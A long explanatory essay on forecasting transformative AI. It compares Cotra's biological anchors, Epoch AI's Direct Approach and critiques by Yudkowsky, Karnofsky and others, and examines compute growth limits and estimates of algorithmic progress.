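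Some evidence pointed the other way. Companies had been slower to sell useful products based on language models than Cotra expected. DeepMind's Chinchilla study had found that, for the best use of a compute budget, training data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, rather than to that number raised to the power of 0.8. Because Cotra had fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, the finding meant the model would need more data and therefore more compute to train.

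Several readers objected that Chinchilla should bring transformative AI closer, because it showed how to get better results from the same compute. The objection is sound unless the brain is a reliable guide to how many parameters a model needs. If a smaller network trained on more data can do the same work, the finding implies an earlier date for transformative AI.

### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published a method that doesn't use the brain at all. Their Direct Approach asks how much compute it would take to train a language model whose scientific writing an expert could not tell from a human scientist's. An AI that could reliably produce such work could presumably do much of the research too. Epoch AI built a timeline model around this idea, using the Chinchilla scaling law:

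loss = *E* + 306 ÷ *N*^0.34 + 411 ÷ *D*^0.28

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because human writing is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

The sum of those two terms also measures, per token, how different the model's writing is from a person's. Each token gives a judge a little evidence about who wrote the text, so if the sum halves, a perfect judge needs to read twice as much to reach the same confidence. Epoch AI wanted a model that could go undetected for about the length of a scientific paper or longer, and chose an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for that length. Human judges are much worse than a perfect one, so a "slowdown factor"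 with a median of about 53 makes the target easier to reach.

The middle of that interval is about 21,000 tokens. Dividing by 53 gives roughly 400 tokens for which the model has to go undetected by a perfect judge. If the judge decides once the odds reach ten to one, the two terms have to add up to no more than about 0.006. The combination of parameters and data that achieves this with the least compute takes very roughly 10³⁴ FLOP and about 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens, far more text than the internet holds.

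Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound. Training a model to imitate human reasoning perfectly would be enough to automate the work, but developers may find a way that takes less compute. In July 2023, Epoch therefore moved the whole distribution closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time. It multiplied each value's distance from 10²⁵, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. In the example, the requirement falls from nine orders of magnitude above 10²⁵ FLOP to about 6.4, or 3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

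With this adjustment and later updates to the growth rates, the model gives a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch AI warns that these figures do not represent its staff's overall views. The median is earlier than Cotra's 2052 partly because the model assumes faster growth in spending and faster progress in algorithms. The rest of the model is not clearly better supported than hers, since the scaling law comes from internet text, not scientific papers, and the slowdown factor comes from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff.

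### What the models assume about ideas

Both models assume that existing methods, or steady improvements on them, will be enough once compute is large enough. Cotra allowed researchers two to five years to work out the details of a training run with the methods of 2020. She gave an 80% probability that the compute in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, though she could see why someone might put that figure closer to a third. The Direct Approach assumes that the scaling law for predicting text holds at a scale many orders of magnitude beyond the models DeepMind tested.

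This assumption leaves more room for new ideas than it may seem to. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, argues that a missing breakthrough makes Cotra's forecast too early only if scientists can't find it in the decades the forecast covers. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he expects a single known weakness in otherwise powerful systems to attract a great deal of money and talent. He is more concerned that even with enough compute for millions of attempts, somebody still has to find a way to let an AI attempt scientific research that many times and score the results.

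A reader who commented on *Draft report on AI timelines* argued that Cotra's framework hardly assumes anything, because people who think something other than compute is missing can put more probability on very large compute requirements. This works well if the missing thing is an idea that saves compute, since developers without it could use more compute instead. But Yudkowsky suspects that no affordable amount of compute would make today's methods sufficient. If he is right, the requirement is effectively infinite, and forecasters can't use the price of chips to predict when someone will have the missing idea.

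According to Epoch AI, Cotra thought her model gave too high a probability for the next few years, when unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could arise, and too low a probability for later decades, when researchers would probably have found other approaches.

### How long compute can keep growing

Training compute is growing much faster than Cotra assumed it would after 2025. Her trends in price and spending imply growth by a factor of about 1.9 a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate the current factor at about four, and Epoch AI estimates it at five.

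Few forecasters expect that rate to last for decades. Epoch AI's earlier *Projecting compute trends* projects that the largest training run will use 10²⁸·⁷ FLOP in 2030, 10³²·⁴ in 2040 and 10³⁵·³ in 2050. It has growth slowing from about 3.6-fold a year in the late 2020s to less than twofold a year in the 2040s. On this projection, the largest run would pass the median for the lifetime anchor in about August 2030, even without better algorithms.

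Electricity is one possible limit on the growth of compute. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) estimates that a network of data centres across the United States could draw between 2 and 45 gigawatts for a single training run. With fast enough connections between the sites, this would support a run of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A company willing to pay for new power stations could get more power if it planned three to five years ahead.

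Chips set a similar limit. Epoch AI found that manufacturers were short of capacity for advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and for high-bandwidth memory. Their expansion plans would still allow a single training run to use the equivalent of 100 million H100s, the leading AI chip Nvidia released in 2022, which is enough for about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Both estimates are two years old, so they don't include the data centres and factories that companies have planned since.

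Money may run out before either of these. If the cost of training keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, a $1 billion run today will be followed in five years by one costing about $525 billion, well above the spending limit Cotra set of 1% of American GDP. Once budgets stop rising, compute will grow only as fast as the amount a dollar buys, which rises 1.5-fold a year. An increase in compute that now takes one year would then take about four.

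*Slowdown After 2028* reaches much the same figure, and expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Repeating the scaling of roughly the first six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. Developers would run out of natural text to train on at about the time the slowdown begins. The main reply is that AI could pay for its own growth. Karnofsky suggests that systems well short of transformative could earn enough to fund larger models, or help engineers make computation cheaper.

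How much a slowdown in compute growth matters depends on how quickly algorithms improve. The median for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is about 15,000 times the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute that electricity supply would allow, 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If better algorithms cut the compute required threefold each year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues use, they would close this gap about nine years after 2020. If they halved it every two to three years, closing the gap would take 28 to 42 years.

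## Whether a missing idea defeats a compute forecast

A forecaster who knows how fast compute is growing still can't predict when AGI will arrive without knowing how much compute it takes. Yudkowsky built his attack on Cotra's report around this problem in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a partly fictional dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. It includes a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the disaster would happen, because nobody knows today's minimum.

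In Yudkowsky's account, the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much compute AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph available compute, but knowledge is much harder to measure, and almost nobody can say how a given amount of it changes the compute required.

### Yudkowsky's premises

Cotra used biology to estimate the compute requirement. Yudkowsky's case against doing so has four premises:

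1. The brain shows how much computation evolution's design uses, and engineers will build something very different.
2. A different design uses computation differently, so the brain's figure says little about the machine's.
3. A new method can change the compute required by a factor that nobody knows in advance.
4. Nobody knows whether today's methods would produce AGI at any scale.

If all four are true, the estimated requirement and the date derived from it are close to worthless, even with a wide range around the estimate.

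Yudkowsky supports the first two premises with an analogy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He thinks comparing their computation is just as misguided, and seems more reasonable only because people know less about how brains compute. The analogy is a strong objection to Moravec, who relied on one figure for one brain, but a weaker one to Cotra, whose anchors span 13 orders of magnitude. Scott Alexander thinks her anchors fit how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have left to go, though he admits that this judgment is partly intuitive.

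For the third premise, Yudkowsky applied Cotra's assumption about algorithms to the past and found two of its implications absurd. If better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years, they made AI about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers should then be able to reproduce any result from 2021 with the techniques of 2006 and 50 times the compute. They should also be able to match GPT-2 with a network designed before the transformer and twice the compute GPT-2 used.

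These were thought experiments, but the history he cites is real. In 2007, the winning entry in Netflix's contest to predict film ratings averaged the answers of 107 separate models. Today a team with that much compute would probably train one larger model. At the time, making a neural network wider helped little and making it much deeper stopped it from learning, so extra compute did little to improve a single network. Later measurements suggest that no single halving time describes the past well. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 91% of the efficiency gains at the largest scale of 2025 to a few innovations that help more as compute grows.

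Yudkowsky made the fourth premise concrete with a prediction. He suspected that if developers scaled up the exact GPT design to the size of a brain, it would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4, which did not yet exist. Today's models are far better than GPT-4, but companies have added reinforcement learning and other techniques since 2021, so these models don't cleanly test his prediction about 2021 methods.

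### Why some expect AGI sooner and others later

Someone who accepted all four premises might answer "I don't know" when asked for a date. Yudkowsky instead expected AGI well before Cotra's 2052. According to Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*, Yudkowsky once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

The imaginary Open Philanthropy in the dialogue argues that if Cotra's brute-force route would work, its date is a rough upper bound, and if it wouldn't, Yudkowsky has no grounds for calling the date too late. He concedes that there is "some justice" in this and splits his view into two claims. He thinks the biological method provides very little information about the date, and he separately thinks 2050 is too late, based on his own model.

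His separate model relies mainly on incentives. Researchers rarely lose knowledge once they have it, so the compute needed for AGI tends to fall. They also look for the route to the next result that takes the fewest resources, and they have no reason to stick to the one in the forecast. A busy field would probably find a better one within thirty years.

Yudkowsky also argues that a machine could match the brain with less computation than the brain uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things in parallel, while a chip can do billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slower parallel one, but the reverse is not generally possible. This is a reasonable argument about what engineers could eventually build, but it doesn't help predict when they will learn how.

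People who expect AGI later often agree with Yudkowsky that today's methods are inadequate. They differ from him on whether a new idea would be a shortcut or a requirement, and this makes a large difference to the probabilities. Suppose that by some year there is a 50% chance that compute will be sufficient for today's methods, and an independent 40% chance that someone will have found a major new method. If either is enough for AGI:

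1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 70%

If AGI needs both:

0.5 × 0.4 = 20%

The possibility of a new idea raises the compute forecast from 50% to 70% in one case and lowers it to 20% in the other. If AGI needs the idea but the idea makes the compute easy to afford, the probability is 40%.

Yudkowsky mostly treats the missing idea as a way to reach AGI sooner. According to Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky expected AGI before the 2050s because either deep learning would succeed quickly or someone would replace it first. Alexander thinks that deep learning did succeed quickly and that Yudkowsky's reasoning was therefore basically right. That judgment is a little early, since AGI has not arrived.

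### What Karnofsky's reply covers

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends Cotra's method while accepting many of the criticisms of it. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error in one giant training run. He expects that narrow systems will become useful first, and that some combination of them will eventually automate enough of science to transform the world.

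His defence is that the method was never meant to pick out a year. A climate model tries to include every major influence on temperature and arrive at a best guess. Cotra's model leaves out influences that will almost certainly matter, so Karnofsky uses it to judge which probabilities would be hard to defend:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds reasonable |
|---|---|---|
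| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33–90% |

Cotra's figures imply that by 2060 companies could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take huge amounts of computation to attempt even once. Researchers would also have had 40 years to solve other problems, about the time between the Apple IIe and Karnofsky's essay. Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He normally takes that phrase to mean a probability of 60–65%, but lowered it to 50% because he thinks such a dramatic claim carries a burden of proof.

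Cotra had similarly argued in her report that by the time one route to AGI becomes affordable, somebody has probably taken it or a cheaper one. This answers the charge that she assumed AGI would come from scaled-up versions of 2020 methods. It also largely answers Yudkowsky's third premise, because a method that cuts the required compute by an unknown factor would bring AGI forward without changing the upper bound.

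The fourth premise is harder to answer, because Cotra's date is an upper bound only if today's methods would work at some affordable scale. Karnofsky responds that something fairly close to current designs, combined with decades of further invention, would probably work. He might well be right, but this is a judgement about ideas that no calculation of compute can support.

Karnofsky's reply also does little to guard against forecasts that are too late. His limit of 50% for 2036 depends partly on his view that there was no particular reason to expect a new paradigm within 15 years. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecasts made in 2026. If those forecasts are right, her model's dates were too late, and an upper bound on the probability can't correct that error.

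### Nostalgebraist's objection

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, worried less about biology than about how much Cotra's result depended on a few assumptions. In Alexander's account, the blogger saw the model as an elaborate wrapper around Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computation. If that trend continues indefinitely, there will eventually be enough compute to meet any requirement, including rerunning evolution. The blogger also complained that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on the AlexNet study and had spent her time on the wrong things. Cotra had acknowledged doing "very little research" on algorithmic trends.

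Alexander rejects the main objection because every forecast takes some things for granted, such as that no meteor will hit the Earth, and Cotra's model is still useful for calculating a date from its assumptions. But the remark about algorithms was later borne out, since the most damaging error was in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. According to Alexander, Cotra assumed a gain of about 30% a year, and the actual gain was about 200%. Over ten years, a 30% annual gain makes each FLOP about 14 times as productive, while a 200% gain makes it about 59,000 times as productive.

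Karnofsky's reply doesn't remove this problem, because the dates of his bounds depend on the same growth rates. He acknowledged that the estimates were very uncertain but did not expect better ones to change the picture radically. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* is more sceptical, arguing that Cotra should have used ranges for several fixed inputs, which would have made the final distribution much wider. The model might then do little to narrow anyone's uncertainty.

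Whether a weak input ruins a forecast depends on what is wrong with it. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* compares the Bio Anchors model to a quick estimate of the number of US car dealerships, made by multiplying and dividing five guesses. If each guess is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically off by a factor of nearly five. If one guess has no connection to reality, the answer has none either. Averaging several anchors does not help if the process that produced them is faulty.

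Nostalgebraist had found a poor estimate of something researchers can measure, whereas Yudkowsky believes nobody can estimate the compute requirement at all until AGI is close. The evidence since 2020 fits nostalgebraist's view better. With Epoch AI's growth rates, Tom Davidson's version of the model gives a date of about 2030. Alexander finds that date plausible mainly because it matches what people now expect, so his judgment only weakly supports the anchors themselves.

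### What researchers say is missing

By 2026 the debate had moved from brains to large language models (LLMs), and critics had become more specific about what LLMs lack. One candidate is continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills after training, as an employee does in a new job. Another is data efficiency, the ability to learn from little data. People can learn to drive with little practice, and Florida requires learner drivers to log only 50 supervised hours before getting a licence. A third is a world model, an internal representation of how things behave that lets a system predict what its actions will do.

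*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), from the AI publication Transformer, describes researchers who have left leading AI companies to pursue alternatives. Some blame the structure of language models, which they believe can't represent the world as people do, while others blame the way companies train them. The alternatives include world models, learning purely by reinforcement, and neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

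Yann LeCun said before leaving Meta in 2025 that scaling language models alone would not lead to human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever's view is more notable because he helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, both of which greatly strengthened the case for scale. He now describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and says the field is returning to research, "just with big computers". He seems to expect ideas and compute to work together.

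OpenAI's Sam Altman has also changed his emphasis. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of scaling, reports that Altman is betting researchers will find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Fourteen months earlier, Altman had said OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Marcus calls this a significant retreat and counts Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis among those who have lost faith in pure scaling.

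Altman's words support a weaker conclusion than the one in Marcus's title. He predicted that a better architecture exists, but today's architecture could still be good enough. Marcus also cites Meta's delay of a new model and Elon Musk's admission that his company xAI was "not built right". Companies can delay models and organise themselves badly for many reasons, so neither is much evidence of a missing idea.

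The expert statements still count as evidence, since several come from people with a financial or professional interest in scaling. But Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. Alexander takes a middle position in *My AI Opinions* (2026), giving a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He writes that one thing that could delay this is a need for continual learning that written notes and other makeshift memory can't meet.

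### How long a missing idea might take

A missing idea would not necessarily mean a long wait. Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that even people who think AGI needs another breakthrough should take early dates seriously. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If *a* years have passed since the last breakthrough, a simple version of the rule gives this chance that the next one takes more than *t* years:

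*a* ÷ (*a* + *t*)

The transformer is nine years old, so there is a 50% chance of an equally important idea within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, Alexander gives a 50% chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five.

The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next idea as big as the transformer takes more than 27 years. It doesn't estimate whether that idea would be the one AGI needs. Its results also depend heavily on the choice of comparison. It gives a 69% chance of another such idea within 20 years, while the record of mathematical conjectures gives an 11% chance of solving one particular open problem in that time.

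Cheaper compute could shorten the wait by letting more people test their ideas. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1*, a forum post about AGI built on a new paradigm, estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, now costs about $200,000. The commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 in five years, but thought cheap compute alone should not raise the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%, though the chance would be higher if a new paradigm could build on language models.

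Language models might also find the missing idea themselves. *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* treats this as a separate possibility, in which language models can't become AGI but can still automate AI research. A compute forecast could then get the date roughly right even though its reasoning was wrong.

### Limits that turned out to be temporary

Researchers have often mistaken a temporary limit for a lasting one:

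| Year | Supposed limit | What overcame it |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Simple neural networks can't compute "one or the other, but not both" | More layers, and backpropagation to train them |
| 2006 | Networks more than a few layers deep don't learn well | New ways to set up and train deep networks |
| 2021 | Language models stop improving at about the level of GPT-4 | Larger training runs and reinforcement learning |
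| 2022 | Models trained on text can't learn that an object moves with its table | GPT-4, mostly through greater scale |

The 1969 proof is still correct for single-layer networks, and only the pessimism many people drew from it was mistaken. The pessimists of 1969 and 2006 were right that something was missing. LeCun's 2022 example needed no obvious new idea, and a mix of scale and new training methods overcame the 2021 limit. The record is therefore evidence against confident claims that AI can't do something, but it doesn't show that scale alone will overcome the next limit.

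A list of limits that AI has overcome also omits the limits that remain. People still learn from far fewer examples than AI does. Optimists have made mistakes too. In the late 1950s, The New York Times described the perceptron, an early neural network, as the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. It took about 60 years to build machines that could talk fluently.

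### Defining a missing idea in advance

Without an agreed definition of a new paradigm, both sides can claim the same event as evidence. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that reasoning models are exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted. GPT-5 probably used less than about ten times GPT-4's training compute, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander considers the change too small to count as a new paradigm, and a commenter on the post largely sided with him. The commenter thought that reasoning gave the field about two years of progress almost for free, but that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

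A testable definition could be that an idea is missing for some ability if existing methods make little progress on that ability while training compute grows a hundredfold, and a new method then achieves it with compute that was already available. Anyone who claims an idea is missing would have to name the ability, the test and the methods that count as existing.

For continual learning, a company could give a model a job with procedures it has never seen and compare its weekly errors over six months with those of new employees. Written notes would count as an existing method, but a new way for the model to adjust its own parameters as it works would not. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years, so a claim made in December 2026 would be due for a check in late 2029.

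If the gap between the model and the employees closed as training runs grew, no idea was missing. If it stayed open until someone found a new learning method, the sceptics were right. If it stayed open and nobody found such a method, the sceptics would have good evidence of a limit but still couldn't predict when it would end.

Early reasoning models would probably not count as a missing idea under this test, which requires a hundredfold gain. Their gain was roughly tenfold, which growth in compute would have matched in about a year and a half. They might count if the threshold were tenfold, so the two sides need to agree on the threshold beforehand.

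They also need to agree on how to treat changes that can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of multimodality, the ability to handle images or sound as well as text. No amount of extra training on text lets a model accept a photograph as input. The definition would therefore count image input as a missing idea for a text-only model, even if engineers already knew how to add it. To avoid this, the list of existing methods has to include techniques that researchers know but have not yet built into the model.

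## How fast algorithms improve and whether that depends on compute

Testing for a missing idea requires separating the effect of a new method from that of extra compute. Measuring algorithmic progress requires the same separation, because a new model usually has both better methods and more compute than the one before it.

The simplest approach is to fix a test score and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it has fallen. If one model needed 10²² FLOP in 2022 and another needed 10²¹ in 2024, the requirement fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

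Few models get the same score, so the trend may be based on only two or three of them. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given score would fall about 244 million-fold (5¹²) a year, which is absurd.

The alternative is to estimate how much of the improvement compute explains, and credit algorithms with the rest. Researchers fit an equation such as this one to many models at once:

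capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures how good a model's methods are. A rise in *b* from year to year suggests that algorithms have improved, but *b* also includes the effects of whatever the equation leaves out, including better training data and any special preparation for the tests.

Some versions also assume that every company has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an economist at METR, has argued that this assumption can make an estimate much too high or much too low. Anson Ho of Epoch AI accepts that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than one of his papers found.

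### The early estimates

In 2013, Katja Grace made one of the first systematic attempts to measure how fast algorithms improve. She compared six areas of computing, including chess, factoring large numbers and machine learning. In many of them, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as better hardware.

Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, which Cotra relied on, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, instead fitted an equation to more than a hundred image-recognition models. They found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI, summarizing that study, attributes roughly 45% of the progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and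 10% to larger datasets.

Language models seemed to have improved even faster. In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Their central estimate was that it halved every eight months, a 2.83-fold improvement per year, which most people round to three. At 2.83-fold per year, a 22,000-fold improvement takes a little under ten years.

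With updated data, the 95% interval around that rate runs from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 64 per year. The data therefore rule out very little, since a decade of progress would compound to a factor of 58 at the low end and about 10¹⁸ at the high end.

### Newer estimates and why they differ

One difficulty is that tests go out of date. Leading models often reach top marks within a year or two, so no single test covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, using 1,324 scores:

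score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. Many models took overlapping sets of tests, so the fit can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test.

The team then needed *k*, the benefit of extra compute. They took it from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size and compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which gives the yearly gain:

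e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimated gain depends heavily on the model family. It is fourfold using Llama 2 alone, fivefold using the first Llama, and twentyfold using Llama 3.1. Extra compute seemed to help the Llama 3.1 models less, so in the equation, algorithms account for more of the field's progress. Using all three families together gives a range of 1 to 50.

Epoch AI lists two other estimates from 2025, one by Scher and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. Ho's tenfold guess is also in the table:

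| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 estimate for language models | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 | 2–40 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho's own guess | 10 | 2–50 |
| Scher's own guess | 20 | 2–200 |

(The two guesses have 80% intervals. The ranges for the other three come from statistical fits.)

The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Ho's guess also covers post-training, such as training on human ratings or training to reason. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from post-training, so the lower figures probably miss something important. The higher figures are hard to check because companies publish little about how much compute they spend on post-training.

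Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the target chosen. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's text prediction 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Training time can also fall because engineers keep the chips busier, which saves money without reducing the FLOP used.

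*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* looks at cost instead. A small model called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The post offers a rough, partly guessed breakdown of this 600-fold saving:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
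| Better use of the chips | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

Algorithmic progress is 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year, if it includes everything except hardware, but about 1.3-fold a year if it includes only the learning algorithm. Both rates describe the same model, so a forecaster who uses one needs to know which definition it is based on.

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, as the fast estimates suggest, the newer model's methods should be nearly a million times more efficient. Ho points out that the two designs do not look that different, and it is hard to name the inventions that could account for such a large gain.

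### Testing the inventions one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran experiments to find those inventions and explain the 22,000-fold gain.

They began with ablations, which replace one part of a system with an older version to see how much worse the system gets. They ran these on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. For each part, they measured the efficiency gain, also called the compute-equivalent gain, at a loss of 5.3, which every version could reach.

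Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function, which determines how strongly each unit responds to its inputs, gave a 1.17-fold gain. A newer method of encoding each word's position gave a 1.44-fold gain. Changes to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large a step training takes at each point, made a difference of less than 5%. The largest of these gains, 1.87-fold, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range. The papers that first proposed such methods tended to report larger gains than later comparisons did.

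The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four changes predicts an efficiency gain of about 3.5 times, but a transformer with all four was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with none. Gundlach and colleagues compare the separate tests to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't fit the old engine, so the test exaggerates how much the newer engine contributed.

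Going all the way from an LSTM to a modern transformer gave a gain of 7.9 at this scale. The team then added figures from other studies for three things they had not tested. These were mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, better datasets, and better ways of splitting text into tokens:

7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

This is about 290 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain.

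### What changes with scale

The team next trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, on text from the web. They fitted a curve to the best loss that each design achieved with *C* FLOP of training compute:

loss − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could remove. A larger *α* means the loss falls faster as compute grows.

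| Design | *A* | *α* |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with 2017-style parts | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two transformers have almost the same exponent, which suggests that the changes between them help about as much at any size. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower, so to match a modern transformer trained with *C* FLOP, an LSTM needs compute that grows as *C*^(0.093/0.067), or about *C*^1.39. The transformer's advantage is about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 10^0.39, or 2.4.

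This gain is scale-dependent, meaning its size changes with the amount of compute used. Gundlach and colleagues found one other large example, in how developers divide compute between a bigger network and more training data. A 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI had recommended putting most of it into a bigger network, and the Chinchilla study corrected this in 2022. Gundlach's team used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the benefit of the correction, which is only about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP but 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute budget they chose to represent 2023.

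Extending all the curves to that budget gives this reconstruction:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the scale-independent changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. The total is equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain each year from 2012 to 2023. It is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, and the team suggests that better data or many small inventions might explain the difference.

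The budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP follows a long-run trend in notable models and is about a thousandth of the largest training run at the time. If the curves held up to that scale, the transformer's advantage would be even greater in the largest models.

### Why the baseline matters

If the efficiency gain from a new method depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method researchers compare against. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with more compute but no new methods. Its efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but doesn't grow relative to an ordinary transformer, because the mixture-of-experts model is twice as efficient as that transformer at every scale.

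Both measurements are correct. An LSTM would need more and more compute to keep up, so the company's lead over it widens. But nobody at the company has discovered anything, and the 63% is not evidence that next year's model will use compute more efficiently than this year's.

A forecast that states the effective compute it requires in terms of 2020 methods should count only gains over those methods. Developers were already using transformers by then, so the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM brings the target no closer. A forecaster who multiplies the growth of physical compute by a rate of algorithmic progress that includes this lead counts part of the benefit of compute twice.

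### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments were very small. The final runs took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips, a model from 2017, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Ho notes that the conclusions rely on extrapolating the curves by about five orders of magnitude, and that scale dependence might change with scale.

A small error in the exponents therefore changes the estimated total gain substantially. When the team varied the gap between the transformer's exponent and the LSTM's by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the finding about where the gains came from is more robust than the 3,360 estimate. The paper's abstract still gives a total of 6,930, from an earlier round of the analysis.

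The LSTM might also have done better with more careful tuning. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, but hardly anyone has tried this with large LSTMs. The study describes a similar case in which researchers long thought stochastic gradient descent, an older training method, was clearly worse for transformers than the newer Adam method, until they found settings that closed much of the gap.

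Other studies give mixed support. In 2021, Droppo and Elibol found that transformers also gain more from scale than LSTMs do in speech recognition, but in 2022, Bansal and others found little difference in translation.

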